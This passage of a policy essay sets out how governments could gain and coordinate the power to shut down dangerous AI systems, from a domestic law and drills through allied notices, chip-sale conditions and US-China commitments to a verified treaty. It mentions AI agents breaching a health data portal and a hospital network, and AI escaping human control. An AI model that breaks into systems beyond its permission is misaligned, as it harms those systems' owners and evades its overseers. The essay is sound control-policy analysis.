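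A data centre can carry out a shutdown order without the developer, but the order may cut off unrelated customers, as with Sobel's amendment. Covering data centres also means listing more companies and budgeting for more drills, although the numbers would stay manageable if the duty applied only to the largest data centres.

Giving one official power over both creates a coordination problem, but leaving the companies to coordinate voluntarily is riskier. Perez cites the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Security companies, domain registries and service providers worked together, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

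The law should cover both the developer and the data centre, and the official should normally start with the developer. The first order should give the developer a short deadline, after which the official can turn to the data centre. If the developer is unreachable, bankrupt or complicit, the official should be able to go to the data centre immediately. The data centre should save the logs before it cuts the power, unless waiting would put lives at risk.

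## From one country to many: a sequence of stages

The eight-part design works inside one country. If a dangerous model runs on a foreign company's servers abroad, the official can at most cut the country off from it. The six stages below would extend the power to models in other countries. They draw on published proposals, including the MATCH Act's deadlines for allies, Perez's conditions for a lawful stop and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's inspections. But the order is new, and no government has adopted or tested it.

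| Stage | What it adds | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A tested power at home | An official can stop one system | A law with all eight parts |
| 2. Domestic companies' services abroad | The same order stops a company's foreign servers | Successful drills, and a law that clearly applies abroad |
| 3. Allied notice and recognition | Allies stop copies on their own territory | Similar laws, and a shared way to identify a model |
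| 4. Chip sales tied to matching powers | Other countries gain a reason to adopt a shutdown law | Chip suppliers agree on one standard and meet it themselves |
| 5. Reciprocal US and Chinese commitments | Each government stops systems that harm the other | Incident reporting and a stopping power in both countries |
| 6. A wider verified agreement | Inspections, and possibly a halt | Chip registers, and inspection methods that rivals trust |

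The sequence assumes that the United States goes first, because it has the most AI to shut down and the most influence over chips. Britain could pass a domestic law and cooperate with allies, but the second and fourth stages would add little there because it has so few frontier developers and chip companies.

### A tested power at home

Before asking other governments to act on its orders, the United States would have to show that its own companies can carry them out. It could publish the results of the twice-yearly drills, including how long each company took to stop a model and whether any copies kept running. It could reasonably move to the next stage once every listed company had stopped the chosen model within an hour in two consecutive drills. Officials would check each company's report against traffic records from its data centres.

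American companies have voluntarily agreed, under an accord with the White House, to set up some of what a shutdown power would need. Administration officials met six signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later. None of the announced milestones lets an official order a shutdown, but the auditors could supply evidence for such an order. The law would have to give them a right to report to the official who issues it, because the companies will be paying them.

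Congress is the most obvious obstacle at this stage, but a badly handled order could do more lasting damage. If an official used the new power as Lutnick used export law in June, without publicly explaining why, allies would have good reason to ignore the next order.

### Domestic companies' services abroad

The next step is to make an order apply to everything a domestic company runs, including its servers in Ireland or Singapore. For a closed model this takes no new technology, as Anthropic showed when it took two models offline worldwide within hours. It would also solve much of the problem with a model that runs in both Slough and Virginia, because an American order to the developer would stop both copies and the company's software could not move the British hospitals' requests between them.

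American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the law should state explicitly that it applies abroad. It should also require the official to warn foreign hospitals and utilities as early as domestic ones.

Officials could check compliance cheaply by sending test requests from several countries to see whether the model still answers. This would catch a service that stayed on by mistake but not a copy that the company kept running for its own use, so officials would still need records from the data centres.

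A foreign government might object by ordering the company to keep serving that country's hospitals. A company might also move a model's weights to a foreign subsidiary. The law could cover subsidiaries, but not a developer that had really moved its business abroad.

President Trump suggested a blunter approach on 20 November, when he said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres in other countries, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried this out, more American machines would be in the United States, where an American order is easiest to enforce. But allies would have fewer machines on their own territory and a stronger reason to develop AI that Washington could not switch off.

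### Notice and recognition among allies

An order to an American developer cannot stop a copy of an open model in Germany or a stolen copy in Japan. German and Japanese officials would have to stop those copies under their own laws. Allies could begin by telling one another what they had stopped and why. They could later agree to recognise one another's orders provisionally, perhaps for seven days, while each country's official decided whether the evidence justified a national order.

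Each notice would have to identify the model precisely enough for a foreign data centre to find it. It could include a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file of the model's weights. Identical copies have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes it, so a search would miss a copy that someone had trained further. The notice should therefore also list known hosts and describe how the model behaves.

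Requests should go in the other direction too. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In such a case, Australian officials can deal with the damage to their own systems but have no power over the agent's servers in America. They should be able to ask the American official for an order and get a reasoned answer within hours.

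Allies could test the arrangement by placing a harmless model in one another's data centres and measuring how long the host country took to find and stop it. They should stay free to act before Washington does, as China and Europe did when they grounded the 737 MAX. Restarting a model would be harder to coordinate than stopping it, because countries without common AI tests might let the same model return weeks apart.

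Secret evidence could stall this stage, because an official may be reluctant to show a foreign government how a dangerous jailbreak works. Under European law, the European Commission also could not simply enforce an American order, because it must decide for itself that restricting a model is necessary and appropriate.

### Chip sales tied to matching powers

Some countries will host large data centres without having a shutdown law or much interest in passing one. Chip exporters could give them a reason by selling large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that meet three conditions:

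- a register of the country's large groups of AI chips;
- a named official with a tested power to stop a system running on them;
- a commitment to answer other members' notices within a fixed time.

The procedure could follow the MATCH Act's, although that bill deals with chip-making equipment, not safety. The exporters would have to meet the same conditions themselves. They would also need to agree on those conditions with each other, or buyers would go to whichever supplier set the weakest ones.

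Inspectors could use location checks and site audits to confirm that the chips were at their registered locations, and observers from other members could attend the drills. An exporter loses most of its influence once it has delivered the chips, so spreading a large order over several years would give the buyer a continuing reason to keep its shutdown power working.

This stage could fail if buyers have a good alternative. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Some of these countries may prefer Chinese chips if those come without conditions. An American government might also drop its own conditions in exchange for a better trade deal.

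Chip sales are a weak way to influence China itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China is unlikely to change its laws to keep access to chips its companies are hardly buying. Newer chips might interest Beijing more, but Trump says he wants to sell it only older ones.

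### Reciprocal commitments by the United States and China

The two countries could start with commitments that are easy to check. Suppose an agent under test in California breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu. The developer tells the American official within hours. The official orders the agent stopped, then sends Beijing the time of the attack, the internet addresses the agent used and confirmation that it has stopped. Chinese officials block the addresses, search the hospital's logs and shut down any copy the agent has left on Chinese servers. Neither government has to reveal the model's weights or the purpose of the test.

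China could partly check such a notice for itself, because the break-in would leave evidence on Chinese machines. If the United States repeatedly failed to report attacks that Chinese investigators later traced to American companies, China would know that the commitment was worthless. A secret training run leaves no comparable evidence in the other country, which is a good reason to start with reporting cross-border attacks and leave limits on development until later.

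Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff for the work. The United States has no federal reporting requirement of this kind, so its government might learn of an attack on China only after the Chinese had found it.

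Once two governments have agreed to notify each other of incidents, each could promise to maintain a working shutdown power, let the other observe a drill, and stop any system on its territory that was attacking the other country. The hardest problem would be telling accidents from espionage. A government that used an AI agent to hack a foreign ministry could report the hack as a test failure, and a government reporting a real accident might not be believed. A government could also withhold a notice because the details would expose its intelligence methods.

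### A wider verified agreement

Most countries could then join a common agreement to maintain shutdown powers. A basic version could require each member to register its large groups of chips, stop dangerous systems on request and admit inspectors to confirm that it can. The agreement would not have to include a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes much further by banning most large training runs.

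Governments would give up little by signing the basic version, since each would benefit from being able to stop a rogue system. To agree to a halt, they would have to give up a possible military and economic advantage and trust that nobody else is secretly pursuing it. They should therefore be able to sign the basic version without committing to a halt.

Before agreeing to a halt, they would need inspection methods that work on computing clusters whose owners don't want to cooperate. They would also need a way to lower technical limits as algorithms improve, and agreement on how the halt would end. Talks could stall over any of these, or because Washington and Beijing each insist on a veto that other countries won't accept.

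### How much computing power each stage covers

The table's rough calculation starts from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance of known large AI clusters and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% elsewhere. The table also assumes, for illustration, that American allies host eight of those ten percentage points and that American companies run half the capacity in every country other than the United States and China.

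| Stage | Calculation | Share of known large clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A tested power at home | American territory | 75% |
| Domestic companies' services abroad | 75 + half of 10 | 80% |
| Allied notice and recognition | 80 + the other half of 8 | 84% |
| Chip sales tied to matching powers | 84 + the other half of 2 | 85% |
| Reciprocal US and Chinese commitments | 85 + 15 | 100% |
| A wider verified agreement | Adds smaller and undeclared clusters | 100%, plus an unknown amount |

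These are upper limits, because a list of the largest companies would leave out some clusters. The three middle stages together add only ten percentage points. Their main value is to stop a dangerous system from moving to the next country, and to give governments practice at cooperating before they have to cooperate with a rival.

The totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's data left out most of the world's AI computing power, so the clusters it had located in the United States made up only 7.5% to 15% of the world total. If China's real share were 30% and the American share 60%, the first four stages would cover 70% instead of 85%.

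Covering 85% of the computing power does not remove 85% of the danger, either. By the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figures for chip speed, about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in four months. That is about 7% of the median estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone. After the first stage, an order against one American model could work well, but a halt on frontier training would have a serious gap until China joined.

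### The ozone precedent

Governments have turned a national restriction into a worldwide one before, to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

- **1978:** The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans.
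- **1985:** Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they agreed to cooperate on research and share information but set no limits.
- **1987:** They agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it.
- **1990:** Members decided to phase the chemicals out completely and created a fund to help poorer countries do so.
- **2009:** The last remaining United Nations member joined.

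The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was a useful start, and a few other countries, including Canada and Sweden, restricted them too. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s. The ban also helped change what American manufacturers wanted. They feared stricter rules at home that their European competitors would escape, and by 1986 their trade association supported international limits. American AI developers subject to a domestic shutdown law might likewise want foreign rivals to face the same duties.

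The protocol also had a well-designed rule for countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, but they could exempt a non-member that proved it was keeping to the same limits. A chip rule could copy this by judging each country on whether its shutdown power works, regardless of what it has signed.

Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and money from a fund. The fund started with $160 million for three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. An equivalent fund for AI could pay for chip registers, trained inspectors and backup systems in hospitals. It could also pay for access to monitored computing power, so that countries could benefit from AI without building their own unmonitored data centres.

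The ozone history supports starting at home, but it counts against leaving China until the fifth stage. The largest producers of CFCs negotiated the 1987 limits together and included the trade restrictions in that agreement, rather than having one bloc impose them beforehand. American officials should therefore talk to China from the beginning, even though binding commitments have to wait until both countries can carry them out.

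The rule for bringing the protocol into force is harder to copy. It required at least 11 ratifications from members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. If an AI agreement required the same fraction of known computing power, the United States could meet the computing threshold alone with its 75%. On the figures above, even a threshold of 85% could leave China out. An agreement that depends on China should name it as a required member.

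### Why AI may be harder

CFC manufacturers could sell substitutes that kept refrigerators just as cold, but a government that wants a military advantage has no comparable substitute for the most capable AI model. This is a problem for a halt, but much less of one for a shutdown power, because a company can still sell its best model once it has added the necessary controls.

Illegal CFC production also did limited damage, because the ozone layer could withstand some of it for a few years, and it was hard to hide forever. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical. Other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. By contrast, a single developer that secretly kept training during an AI halt might build the system the halt was meant to prevent, and atmospheric measurements would not detect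 the training.

The difference in available time is even greater. Nine years passed between the American spray-can ban and the Montreal Protocol. If the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability kept falling to a third each year, then after nine years a training run at a fixed limit could achieve what had once taken almost 20,000 times as much computing. That trend may not last, but if the stages took as long as the ozone treaties did, they would probably be completed too late to control training by counting chips.

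### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have been discussing the dangers of AI since 2023, with little success at first. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how an American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI that escapes human control. People who attended said the Chinese officials treated this as an academic concern and quickly turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap". But in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

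The release of Anthropic's Mythos model revived the talks in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September the two governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. The White House announced the system on 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit.

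*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the White House wrote "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". The difference would matter only if one side later argued that an ordinary model was not "super" enough to require a notice. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) identifies larger gaps. The governments had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

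VOA collected suggestions for filling these gaps. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

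Triolo's trigger is more useful for stopping a system because it would allow a warning before the hospital closed. But it could produce far too many notices if it covered every minor intrusion. The governments could solve this by sending routine cases in a weekly list and using the emergency line only when an agent was still active or had reached an essential service.

### What happened in November

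Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

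That understanding is a poor model for later stages. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Outsiders could hardly tell whether an officer had considered an attack carefully or had approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds. A promise to hold a drill in which each country stops a harmless test system would be smaller but much easier to check.

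Trump's position on AI regulation is unclear. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety. The next day Trump told journalists at the White House that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ.

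He may have contradicted himself, or he may object to international bodies and universal rules but not to a deal he negotiates with Xi. In the second case, incident notices and matching shutdown powers are possible under his presidency, but not a treaty with an international inspectorate. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is less hopeful. He said the limited results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what the US-China relationship can support, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

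As of early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the channel usable by agreeing on three modest steps: naming the office on each side that answers at night, defining one type of incident that requires a call, and holding a test.

### The proposals to slow the frontier

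In July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that, according to Perez, called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

On 12 September Amodei published a fuller plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) describes the plan's three steps as placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

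Embedded evaluators would be most useful for a domestic shutdown power. They could see an internal model misbehave before any customer saw it, which would ease the shortage of independent evidence. But they would need a legal right to report directly to the official, and protection if the company wanted to remove them afterwards.

Coordination between companies is harder. Competition authorities may treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal cartel, so a government would probably have to authorise it and check that the companies were not also fixing prices. Companies that did not join could gain customers while the others waited. The third step faces the same obstacles as any agreement with China.

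Perez objects that proposals about the pace of development don't settle how to stop a system that is already running. The Hugging Face attack supports his point. But slower development and a shutdown power can support each other. A slower pace gives governments more time to build the power, and an official who has it can act when a company breaks its promise about a particular model.

### Agreement first

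ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would both put an international agreement ahead of a long domestic halt. The best argument for moving quickly to an agreement is that delay makes it harder to enforce. The companion page to If Anyone Builds It warns that as chips spread and algorithms improve, governments will find it harder every month to locate the computers that matter. It adds that AI systems able to automate AI research might be easy to copy and cheap to run. A government that spent five years perfecting domestic drills and allied notices might then have missed its chance to control training.

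This argument is strong for a halt but weaker for stopping individual systems, because a treaty's members cannot switch anything off until they have officials, controls and data-centre records. US ratification would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress has not yet passed even a domestic shutdown bill. Negotiators could reasonably start now, but a treaty would still need most of what the earlier stages would build.

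### Chip controls first

Others would begin with chips, since the United States can restrict them without China's consent and already has the laws to do so. The companion page to If Anyone Builds It estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to recreate the supply chain for advanced chips. If that is right, export controls could give governments time to take the other steps. The page also recommends tracking AI chips internationally now, even if governments are not yet convinced of the danger, so that they can still intervene later.

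Tracking chips and refusing to sell them are separate policies that belong at different points in the sequence. Tracking should begin with the domestic law, because every month without it adds chips that inspectors may never find. Refusing to sell does more diplomatic harm, as the failed talks in 2024 showed. If the United States denies China chips regardless of what China does about safety, it has nothing left to offer in exchange for a reciprocal shutdown power.

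### If cooperation fails

Governments might also slow AI without a treaty, by threatening one another. In a scenario Barnett and Scher call "Threat of Sabotage", each country watches its rivals' most advanced projects and is ready to disrupt them, perhaps with a cyberattack, so none dares to move too far ahead.

The arrangement requires an AI project to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing its model but open enough for rival governments to track and damage it. If better algorithms let a developer work with fewer chips, rivals might no longer detect the project. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high, compared with low for an internationally coordinated halt.

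Countries could end up in such a standoff without choosing it if talks fail and each side still fears the other's next model. Barnett and Scher ask whether promises not to attack, or an agreement to share AI's benefits, could turn the standoff into a verified agreement. An incident channel would be valuable even during a standoff, because a government whose data centre had just failed would need to find out quickly whether it was under attack.
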